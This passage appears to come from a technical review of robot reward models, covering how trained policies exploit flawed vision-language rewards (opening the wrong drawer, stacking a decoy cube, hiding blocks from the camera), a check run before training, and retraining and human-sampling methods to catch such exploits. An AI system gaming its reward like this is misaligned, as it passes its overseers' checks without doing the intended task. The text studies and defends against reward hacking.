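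The calculation treats each class's reward as constant, but some of the other failures score much higher than 0.18, and training favours those. This is probably one reason why the average score rose by 0.14 in the experiment but by only 0.10 in the calculation. Luo and colleagues instead reweight each of the 512 rollouts by its own score. With $\beta$ chosen to match the measured rise in reward, their version predicts gains of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. The measured gains over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

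Even this version is an approximation for a full policy network. Reweighting only changes how often the policy does things it already did, but training can also create new behaviour. The drawer training kept each update small rather than penalising the total distance from the initial policy. The rule correctly predicted the direction of every clear change, but some of the predicted sizes were far from the measured ones. For one control reward, it predicted a 28-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 15.5 points.

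The constant-score calculation suggests that more training with this reward would not soon fix the problem. As $\beta$ falls, wrong-object failures would keep increasing until the average score of all rollouts reached 0.61. At that point, they would make up about 37% of rollouts, and other failures only about 4%. Wrong-object failures would then start to decline because successes score slightly higher.

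### When success falls

Under strong optimization, the class averages matter less than the highest scores, because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows very quickly with $r$ when $\beta$ is small. In an invented example, successes always score 0.70. Half the wrong-object failures score 0.90 and half score 0.30, so their average is only 0.60. Everything else scores 0.10.

| Strength of optimization | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
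|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| $\beta=1$ | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 21% | 79% | under 1% |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

At first, the rates of success and wrong-object failure rise together. Once the other failures have almost disappeared, the wrong-object failures that score 0.90 can become more common only if the success rate falls. This is overoptimization, which here is a later stage of the same process that first raised the success rate.

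Luo and colleagues saw success fall in a more restricted experiment, where the policy network stayed fixed and training changed only how often the robot used each of 24 noise sequences. The policy can concentrate on whichever sequence scores best, which allows very strong optimization. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In a second run with the same method, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53, although the fall in success could be due to chance.

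The restricted experiment covered both tasks, two training algorithms, and LIV as well as Robometer. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs. Across 26 combinations of training run and test condition, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The predictions weren't pure forecasts, since Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ from the rise in reward each run had achieved.

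### Predicting the stacking results

Luo and colleagues' other task was a harder test of the rule. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. Stacking the decoy is a wrong-object failure. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When they swapped the positions of a red cube and a decoy of nearly the same red, the policy usually still reached for the same place.

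If the policy chooses between positions, it trades a stack of the target against a stack of the decoy. The relevant comparison is then between those two outcomes, rather than between decoy stacks and all rollouts. With the nearly red decoy, Robometer's average scores for the initial policy were:

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
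| Nearly red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer scored either cube higher when it came from the second position. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that decoy stacks would increase when the decoy was in the second position and the target in the first. They predicted no increase if the cubes were swapped.

A third prediction covered training with the target in the first position and a decoy that was nearly red in some episodes and blue in others. A blue cube taken from the second position scored only 0.17. The policy chooses one position for both colours, so the low scores for blue stacks should push it towards the first position, where the target is.

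All three predictions held. In the arrangement expected to cause problems, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts under Robometer, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two, Robometer training cut decoy stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to at least 84%.

With the same fixed reward model, and so the same ability to identify the named cube, one robot mostly stacked the wrong cube and others never did. A policy can succeed with this flawed reward because the error happens to lead it to the target, but it may well fail if someone later moves the cubes. A high success rate in one arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can identify the cube named in the instruction.

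### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's rollouts, Luo and colleagues turned it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

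Wrong-object failures compete with all rollouts on the drawer task and with stacks of the target in stacking. The table shows the check's record in all nine studies that trained the full network. Its last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under a true reward. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.

| Task and starting policy | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures | Difference from true reward |
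|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer | rise (made after training) | 14% to 25% | +9.2 points |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | rise | 14% to 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer, used as Liang and colleagues do | rise | 14% to 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, earlier reward training | Robometer | rise (made after training) | 17% to 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | re-rendered Robometer | no rise | 14% to 16% | 0.0 |
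| Stacking, target first, nearly red decoy | Robometer | rise | 20% to 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second, nearly red decoy | Robometer | no rise | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | Robometer | no rise | 18% to 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, nearly red decoy | re-rendered Robometer | no rise | 20% to 0% | 0.0 |

All nine of the check's predictions were correct, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. The check needed between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person could label videos of the check's rollouts by hand.

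However, the nine studies are not independent tests, because they cover two tasks and several share a starting policy or a reward model. Most also have only three training runs per reward. The stacking results are the strongest evidence, because moving the cubes or adding a decoy changed the prediction, and the outcome changed with it.

Stacking also shows that the check requires judgement. With the target in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average and all rollouts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two, as on the drawer task, would have raised a false alarm. Luo and colleagues avoided this mistake because they had studied how the initial policy chose between cubes. Someone who knew their policy less well might not know which outcomes compete.

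The check also can't assess a failure that doesn't occur in the sample. If the initial policy opens the wrong drawer in 0.5% of rollouts, a sample of 120 rollouts has a 55% chance of containing no example. At that rate, a training run of 5,040 rollouts could include about 25 examples, even before the policy learned to repeat the behaviour.

Finally, the check requires someone to name the failure classes in advance. Suppose a few of the drawer task's other failures earn a high score because the arm blocks the camera. The low average for that class would hide their scores, just as the overall AUROC hid the wrong-object failures. The policy could then learn to block the camera even if the check had found no problem with wrong-object failures.

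### Repairs that did not work

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only delays the problem. Luo and colleagues tested the policies with earlier reward training at four stages of their drawer runs. Wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. Stopping early would have avoided some of these failures but given up much of the gain in success.

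Training on Robometer's score minus its score for the distractor would favour the wrong drawer. This method scores each video under "open the middle drawer" and again under "open the top drawer", then uses the first score minus the second as the reward. It would work if naming the top drawer lowered the score of a video in which the middle one opens, but with Robometer it raised the score. The difference was about −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures.

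Luo and colleagues also tried setting the reward to zero whenever an object other than the named one moved more than 1 mm. But 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer more than 1 mm, so the rule withheld nearly all the reward for success. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 rollouts. Wrong-object failures fell from 72 to 29, but mostly because the robot rarely achieved anything. In this case, removing false-positive rewards did more harm than good because the rule created so many false negatives.

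A reward based on outcome labels worked better than Robometer. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulated drawer rollouts labelled as successes or failures, then used its estimate as the reward for the policy that had already been trained with a reward. Success rose by 15.8 points, nearly twice as much as under Robometer, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's estimate by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the labels were available. But the classifier was specific to one task, and the main attraction of a general reward model is that it avoids labelling rollouts for each task.

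### Putting the other objects back

The repair that needed no labels changes the video instead of the reward model. After each rollout, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer would normally score. It moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its initial position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were at that moment, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the edited frames with the original instruction.

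If the robot has opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so the robot earns little reward. If it has opened the middle drawer and nudged the upper one, the new frames still show the middle drawer open, so the robot keeps its reward for succeeding. Keeping this reward is the advantage over the rule that set the reward to zero.

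On the initial policy's drawer rollouts, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, scores for decoy stacks fell to 0.01, while scores for target stacks stayed at 0.55. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase on either task.

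Three training runs per task confirmed this. In stacking, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as under the simulator's completion signal. Luo and colleagues also scored frames that they had re-rendered without resetting the objects. Wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from resetting the objects, not from re-rendering the frames.

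On the physical robot, the three policies trained on the re-rendered drawer reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Their success rate was about the same, at 18.3%.

Training still has to take place in a simulator, because camera footage can't be used to restore an earlier moment and move one object without disturbing the rest. The method also requires a list of the objects each instruction names. This list is easy to make for "open the middle drawer", but Luo and colleagues used only one instruction per task, and an instruction such as "clear the table" may not name the objects that have to move. In other tasks, the robot has to push an obstacle aside, and putting it back would make success look impossible in the resulting picture.

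Resetting other objects also cannot correct a mistake about the named object. In Assemble-Nut, for example, the robot earned reward for holding the correct nut in the wrong place, and the edited frames would look the same as the originals.

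## Does retraining the reward model on the policy's own failures stop the exploitation?

Luo and colleagues collected the 384 labelled rollouts for their outcome classifier only once. If longer training led the policy to a new kind of failure, the classifier would not be updated to account for it. The obvious remedy is to label the policy's new behaviour during training and retrain the reward model on it.

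### The retraining loop

A full version of the loop has six steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward model for a set number of rollouts.
2. Score the recent rollouts and pick out those with high scores.
3. Label each of these as a success or a failure, using a person's judgement or the simulator's record.
4. Add the failures to the reward model's training data as negative examples and the successes as positive ones.
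5. Retrain the reward model on the old and new data together.
6. Go back to step 1, and stop when few of the high-scoring rollouts are failures.

On the drawer task, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost as often as the right one, and Robometer had scored both outcomes similarly. Nearly half of the high-scoring rollouts would therefore be wrong-object failures, the hard negatives needed to retrain Robometer.

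A failure with a high score also corrects the reward model more strongly. Suppose the model computes its success probability as $D = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ from an internal score $z$. For a negative example, the loss changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dz}\left[-\log(1-D)\right] = D.$$

A wrong-drawer rollout that scores 0.61 therefore pushes $z$ down 3.4 times as hard as a clumsy failure that scores 0.18.

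Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran an early loop of this kind on Atari games and simulated robots, without language instructions. Their labels were comparisons. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ predicts that choice from the total reward of each clip:

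$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t \in \text{clip } i} \hat r_t.$$

If the reward model's predicted rewards add up to 2 for a clip of an exploit and 1 for a clip of proper play, the model gives the exploit a 73% chance of being preferred. When the person chooses proper play instead, training lowers the exploit's total and raises the total for proper play.

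Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent first learned from an expert's recorded games. An annotator then compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's early play, and the reward model trained on those labels. Next, the agent trained for a while, the annotator compared pairs from its latest play, and the reward model trained again. This cycle repeated until the annotator had given 6,800 labels. The researchers chose the clips at random, so an exploit had to become fairly common before it was likely to be labelled.

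### Fixed and updated reward models compared

Both groups tested what happens when the labels stop reflecting what the policy currently does. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training in one condition and throughout training in the other. Both conditions used essentially the same number of labels, 700 for the simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari, supplied by a program that knew the true reward. The policies with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, the reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

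To give a fixed reward model a better chance of working, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from their most successful ordinary run, after it had trained on the full set of labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games it overoptimized the reward model, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true game score collapsed.

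Together, the two experiments rule out the simplest explanations. The frozen model in the second experiment was trained on both skilled play and beginners' mistakes, and it had more labels than an updated model has for most of its training. But its labels described another agent's behaviour. The new agent took a different route through the game and reached states the first agent had rarely or never visited.

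Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the drops were temporary. Retraining therefore did not prevent exploits, but once an exploit became common, the annotator could label it, and the policy then lost the reward for it.

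This is the best evidence that retraining works, but most of the labels came from a program that read the true score. Labels from real annotators gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. This happened even though the reward model was still training on new labels, because retraining can't remove a false-positive reward that the labels support.

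A third comparison uses a method that retrains the reward model without new human labels. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) introduces VICE, which trains a classifier to distinguish examples of success from states the current policy reaches. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), training alternates between updating this classifier and training the policy with the logarithm of the success probability as its reward. The baseline was a classifier trained once, using states from a policy that acted at random as negatives.

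VICE did better than the fixed classifier on every task. The gap was small in a maze but large for a simulated four-legged robot and for an arm pushing an object, a task the fixed classifier failed to solve. A random policy seldom pushes an object almost to its target, so the fixed classifier had probably seen very few near misses. However, VICE also estimates the success probability differently, by accounting for how the environment responds to actions, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole method rather than of retraining alone.

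### How the loop can fail

Successes mislabelled as failures become a bigger problem as the policy improves, even if the annotator's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a careful annotator checks 100 high-scoring rollouts and mislabels 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. If half the rollouts are successes, 5% of the new negatives (the rollouts marked as failures) are mislabelled. If 95 are successes, the annotator marks about 4.75 of them as failures and correctly marks 4.75 of the five real failures, so half of the new negatives are mislabelled. Late rounds therefore need more careful labels than early ones, or a second check of every rollout marked as a failure.

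VICE avoids the need for labels by treating everything the policy does as a negative, which exposes it to the same problem as AGILE. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* extends VICE with active queries, which ask a person to label selected states.

Even with correct labels, a classifier can become so good at rejecting the policy's states that it gives the policy almost no reward to learn from. In *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), a VICE classifier supplies the reward for a real robot and takes its negative examples from the robot's own trajectories. Telling the robot's states from goal states is easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training. The paper therefore calls it critical to regularise the classifier, which means restricting how closely it can fit its training examples.

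After retraining, the reward model may also start to reward an old exploit again, and the policy can then relearn it. This may happen if the training data keep only recent behaviour, as AGILE's buffer did, because the examples of an exploit disappear some time after the policy abandons it. Ibarz and colleagues stored every labelled pair, which keeps the old examples but still dilutes them as new pairs are added. If 50 pairs expose an exploit when the store holds 1,000, they make up 5% of the training data, but only 0.7% once it holds 6,800. An easy safeguard would be to keep a recording of every known exploit and score it again after each round.

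Every update to the reward model also changes the reward that the policy is trying to maximise. Christiano and colleagues chose training algorithms that cope with a changing reward, and had to adjust one of them so that the policy kept exploring after the reward changed. They also rescaled the rewards to a constant spread, because comparisons don't determine the scale. Ibarz and colleagues used an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience. They stored the experience without its rewards and calculated those with the current reward model when needed, so that outdated rewards wouldn't mislead the agent. The changing reward seems to have done little harm in their experiments, since a fixed reward never gave significantly better results.

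The most serious limitation may be that a new exploit replaces the old one. Once opening the wrong drawer no longer earns a reward, the policy might block the camera instead. If six distinct failures can each earn more than success and each round of retraining removes one, the loop needs six rounds. It needs fewer if the reward model generalises, for example by learning from one wrong drawer that the named drawer matters. The Atari experiments did not count the exploits or measure how often one led to another. Both groups also collected labels more slowly as training went on, so a late exploit would probably have lasted longer before anyone labelled it.

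### Making negatives from wrong instructions

Changing the instruction on a recording can create a negative example without anyone judging the rollout. If a robot has gone to the yellow key, its recording is almost certainly a failure under the instruction "go to the blue ball". In Fake Conditioning, Żołna and colleagues replace the instruction on each of the policy's recordings with a random different one and use the result as a negative example. Expert demonstrations with their original instructions remain the positives. The policy always receives the original instruction, so the swap affects only the discriminator.

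Fake Conditioning largely removes mislabelled successes, because even a perfect rollout becomes a failure under most other instructions. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues tested it on PutNextLocal, the hardest of their three BabyAI tasks, in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning (Student Abstract)* (2020). With about 31,000 demonstrations, an eighth of the full set, it raised success from 77.2% to 99.5%. In the full paper, the corresponding rise is from 80.8% to 99.1%.

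These figures also depend on letting the agent end the episode when it decides it has finished. Without a special action for this, success on PutNextLocal fell from 99.6% to 15.9% in a test that combined Fake Conditioning with a second discriminator, described below.

The swapped instructions leave out the failures that matter most for exploitation. Suppose the instruction is "put the green ball next to the red key" and the agent drops the ball one cell too far away. If the recording is paired with a random new instruction, such as "put the grey box next to the blue ball", the discriminator learns that green balls and red keys are wrong for that instruction, but not that one cell too far is a failure. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator is no longer trained on the policy's attempts paired with the original instruction, and that the agent could exploit the resulting errors.

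Random swaps also rarely produce wrong-object failures like those on the drawer task. For example, 18 objects and instructions that name two of them in order would give $18 \times 17 = 306$ instructions. For any recording, 32 of the other 305 instructions change only one of the two objects, so about 90% of random swaps are easier to reject than a single wrong object. Only one of the 305 keeps both objects and reverses their order.

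The discriminator can reject many of these negatives without watching the agent. If the new instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the first frame is enough to reject the example. A discriminator that relies on this shortcut gets high accuracy on its training data while learning little about what a completed task looks like.

Żołna and colleagues added a second discriminator, the Done Detector, to fill some of these gaps. Its positives are complete demonstrations and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut off before the end, all with the correct instruction. The policy's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. An unfinished demonstration in which the expert still holds the ball beside the key is a near miss that nobody has to label. But an expert who is about to succeed doesn't make the mistakes that a policy makes, so the detector still has no examples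 of a ball dropped in the wrong place.

### Learning from rollouts with unknown outcomes

Xu and Denil treat the policy's rollouts as unlabelled, so their loss, like the positive-unlabeled loss given earlier, has to subtract what the successes among those rollouts contribute:

$$(1-\eta)L_F = L_U - \eta L_S.$$

Here $L_U$, $L_S$ and $L_F$ are the average losses from treating the unlabelled rollouts, the successes and the failures as negative, and $\eta$ is the share of rollouts that succeed.

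With a flexible neural network, the subtraction can go wrong. Take $\eta = 0.5$ and a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations, giving each a score of 0.9 and every policy rollout 0.1. Then $L_U = -\log 0.9 = 0.11$ and $L_S = -\log 0.1 = 2.30$, so the estimated loss on failures is $0.11 - 1.15 = -1.04$. A real average loss can't be negative, so this value is a sign of memorisation. Xu and Denil therefore limit how far it can reward the discriminator:

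$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + \max\left(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]\right).$$

As before, $E$ is the set of successful examples and $U$ is the unlabelled experience. The constant $\beta$ allows for noise in small samples and was zero in most of their experiments.

The loss was tested on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one block on another. Neither task involved language. As the policy learned to lift, a discriminator trained by the usual method recognised fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as successes. With the new loss, the discriminator still recognised all of them and rejected held-out failures. The lifting policy came close to the expert's performance, and the stacking policy clearly beat the usual method but didn't reach the best possible result.

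Xu and Denil also applied the idea directly to exploitation. They trained an ordinary reward model $r(s)$ on scored states, then trained a discriminator $D(s)$ to recognise states like those the reward model had learned from. The policy received

$$\hat r(s) = [D(s) > 0.5]\; r(s),$$

so reward dropped to zero in unfamiliar states. Without this restriction, one policy posed as if walking but stayed where it was. Another dropped the object once the gripper was out of the camera's view, and a third hid all the blocks from the camera. The restricted reward went to zero soon after the walker stopped or the view became unusual. Taking the lowest score from several reward models worked less well on the walking task, where performance improved at first and then declined because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

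The restriction would probably help if a robot learned to block the camera, but it would do little against a robot that opens the upper drawer in full view, because those states look familiar and the reward model scores them wrongly. The best value of $\eta$ also varied between tasks, from 0.25 to 0.7. Xu and Denil derive a version of the loss that uses some known failures alongside the demonstrations and unlabelled rollouts. They did not test it, but it would suit the retraining loop well because people could label the high-scoring failures and leave the rest unlabelled.

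### Failures built into a general reward model

The large robot reward models of 2026 use similar methods on a much larger scale, before any policy trains on the reward. They are meant to learn about enough failures that nobody has to retrain them for each task.

Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe each of RoboReward's successful videos in detail, and a language model to propose the mismatched instructions, which the robot had carried out only partly or not at all. For a robot that had put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" counted as partial progress and "clean the pot on the stove" as failure. A final check removed examples whose instruction or score did not match the video. The researchers also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction, much as the Done Detector does.

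They combined these examples with real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by people. The table shows how removing parts of the training data affected the 4-billion-parameter model's error. The error is the average distance from the correct score on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena trials |
|---|---|---|
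| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures improved results substantially overall but made no difference on the RoboArena trials, where the failures came from policies' own attempts. This weakens the case for using artificial failures to defend against exploitation. Most of the benchmark was produced by the same process as the artificial training data, although people checked every test example, so part of the overall improvement may come from training on the same type of failure as the test. However, all three versions were also trained on real RoboArena failures from the same type of robot, which may have left little for the artificial failures to add on those trials.

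In robot trials, 6,000 steps of training on scores from the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey to a towel and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. Success reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each figure is based on 20 trials. Lee and colleagues did not report how many of the remaining failures earned a high reward, so it is unclear whether the gap between RoboReward and human rewards is due to exploitation.

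Liang and colleagues built Robometer around comparisons between two videos. The model learns which of the two better carries out an instruction, as well as how much progress the robot has made in each frame. The training pairs come from three sources:

- A successful attempt and a worse one with the same instruction, including real failures by trained policies.
- Videos of two different tasks with only one of the instructions. The video of the other task gets a progress score of zero in every frame.
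- A normal video and one in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The correct progress score falls during the reversed part.

Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of real failures in an experiment in the LIBERO simulator. They trained three versions of the model and tested how well each ranked successful and failed attempts at 90 unfamiliar tasks. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

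| Training | Rank correlation | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on 1,709 successful demonstrations | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| The same demonstrations, with comparisons added | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Comparisons and 1,929 failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If there are no ties, these correlations mean that the models put about 82%, 87% and 96% of pairs in the right order. Adding real failures therefore cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 13% to 4%, a larger improvement than comparisons had made without them. The gain was smaller on recordings of real robots in places the models had not seen (correlations of 0.31, 0.54 and 0.64). Policies trained on two LIBERO tasks also learned fastest with the third model.

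The failed attempts came from sources other than the policy later trained on the reward, so this experiment supports training the reward model on failures in general. It doesn't show whether adding the policy's own latest failures would help further.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real robot, testing each policy 20 times. The policy trained on Robometer succeeded 17 times (85%) and the one trained on RoboReward 11 times (55%). With so few trials, some of the difference could be luck. They attribute the gap to RoboReward giving high scores for picking up the wrong object. The score also decided when an attempt was finished, so a mistaken high score both reinforced the error and ended the attempt early. On a two-stage task, training on Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training on RoboReward left it at 20%.

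Luo and colleagues later found the same kind of error in Robometer when the wrong object was another drawer of the same cabinet. This may be because Liang and colleagues made their negatives by drawing the second task from the whole collection, so most pairs would have differed in obvious ways, such as a drawer in one video and a cup in the other. Training on a million recordings did not ensure enough pairs that differed only in the drawer's position. A policy exploiting the error would have supplied many of these examples.

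### The closest test with language instructions

Żołna and colleagues came nearest to testing whether the discriminator needs to train on the policy's own behaviour when the task is given as an instruction. They made the wrong-instruction negatives either from the policy's recordings or from the expert's alone, so in the second case the discriminator never trained on anything the policy did. The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs, with the full set of demonstrations and with an eighth of it.

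| Task and demonstrations | Expert's recordings | Policy's recordings | Expert's, with Done Detector | Policy's, with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 87.3% | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| PickupLoc, all | 94.6% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| PutNextLocal, all | 53.1% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The most striking result is the three-run average of 53.1% on PutNextLocal with all the demonstrations. At least two of the runs must have ended below 80%, because two runs at 80% would have put the average above 53.1% even if the third had scored zero. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited a discriminator trained only on expert recordings. This is plausible, but they don't report how much reward the failed episodes earned.

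The Done Detector raised that figure to 99.6%, although it too used only the expert's recordings. On this task, examples of unfinished work were an adequate substitute for recordings of the policy's behaviour. They were not quite adequate on PickupLoc, where the version that used the policy's recordings scored 2.6 to 3.4 points higher.

Comparing the policy directly with the expert was less reliable. Żołna and colleagues tried another extra discriminator that ignored the instruction and treated all the policy's recordings as negatives. When the demonstration set was smallest and negatives came from the expert's recordings, it raised success on PickupLoc from 72.5% to 88.9% but cut it on PutNextLocal from 91.0% to 37.6%. They suspect the drop occurred because the policy's successes were mislabelled as negatives.

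These experiments don't isolate the effect of retraining on failures. The policy's recordings entered the training data with the wrong instructions, so the main discriminator was never trained on a correctly labelled failed attempt at the original instruction. The policy's recordings also showed more varied behaviour than the expert's, which could have helped even without repeated updates. The Atari studies isolated the value of fresh labels but did not use instructions. Lee et al. and Liang et al. used instructions and real robots but did not retrain their reward models while the policies learned.

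## How much human checking is needed, and what should be checked?

Someone has to find the policy's failures before they can be used for retraining, and nobody can watch every rollout. A person might check rollouts to measure true success, to find out whether the policy has learned an exploit, or to label data for retraining. Each purpose needs a different sample. Only random rollouts give a fair estimate of success. Exploits earn reward, so they are quickest to find among high-scoring rollouts. Retraining benefits most from rollouts that the reward model misjudges, including successes with low scores.

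### What a random sample can tell

If a person judges $n$ random rollouts and a share $\hat p$ of them succeed, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Bahdanau and colleagues judged 200 episodes by eye and found 58% of them successful, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 800 episodes.

Training rollouts are often unrepresentative. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an operator watched for positions where the policy often failed and restarted the robot from them. This is useful practice, but the success rate in those rollouts would understate how well the policy does from ordinary starting positions. An operator who takes over during a rollout inflates the success rate, so an evaluation should count assisted rollouts as failures, as Zhang,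 Cheng and colleagues (2026) did in *EvoHIL*.

Detecting an exploit takes only one example, but a rare exploit may not appear in the sample. The earlier formula for a policy stumbling on an error, here $1-(1-f)^n$, also gives the chance that $n$ random rollouts include an exploit that occurs in a share $f$ of them. For a 95% chance, the sample needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit at least once, a person needs to check 59 random rollouts if it occurs in 5% of them, 299 if it occurs in 1%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. If they find no exploit in 200 random rollouts, then at 95% confidence one could still occur in up to 1.5% of all rollouts, or about 75 times in 5,000.

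These figures hold only if the person recognises every exploit. If they recognise only half the cases, an exploit that occurs in 5% of rollouts takes 119 rollouts to detect instead of 59.

### What changes when people inspect only high scores

Suppose 30% of rollouts succeed and 1% use an exploit. The reward model gives high scores to every rollout that uses the exploit and to 80% of the successes. High-scoring rollouts are then 25% of the total, and 4% of them use the exploit. A person who inspects only high-scoring rollouts needs to check 74 for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, compared with 299 when sampling from all rollouts.

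However, 96% of the inspected rollouts are successes, which says nothing about the true success rate of 30%. The sample also can't reveal any of the successes that the reward model missed. Both problems disappear if the person judges some low-scoring rollouts as well and weights the two groups by their share of the total:

$$0.25\times0.96+0.75\times0.08=0.30.$$

The table compares three ways of spending 200 judgements in this example.

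| Rollouts judged | Chance of seeing the exploit | Margin for the success rate | Missed successes found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random | 87% | ±6.4 points | 12 |
| 200 high-scoring | over 99% | no estimate | 0 |
| 100 high-scoring, 100 low-scoring | 98% | ±4.1 points | 8 |

The split sample is better than the random one for detecting the exploit and measuring success. It finds fewer missed successes, but enough to show that the reward model has a problem.

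The exploitation test set out at the start asks whether rewarded failures have become a larger share of all rollouts. A person only needs to check high-scoring rollouts for this test, because that share is the fraction of rollouts with high scores multiplied by the fraction of those that failed, here $0.25\times0.04=1\%$. The person has to choose the rollouts at random from everything above the threshold. If they check only the very highest scores, they may see only successes and miss an exploit that scores slightly lower.

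### Asking people during robot training

Researchers built human checks into robot training well before the current vision-language graders. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues gave a classifier 80 images of success for each of three tasks. At fixed intervals during training, a person labeled one state as a success or not. This was always the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last check.

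The person is asked about the highest-scoring state because the policy seeks out high scores, and only a state with a high score can be a false positive. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common approach, did not work well. Choosing the top score is efficient when an exploit outscores everything else. If the exploit occurs in 1% of states and each question is about the highest-scoring of 250 states, a single question has a 92% chance of revealing it.

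The real-robot runs lasted 90 minutes to four hours. The table shows each policy's success over ten trials. All the classifiers started from success images. "Visited states as negatives" refers to the VICE method described earlier.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Visited states as negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
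| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A few dozen answers made a large difference, although ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

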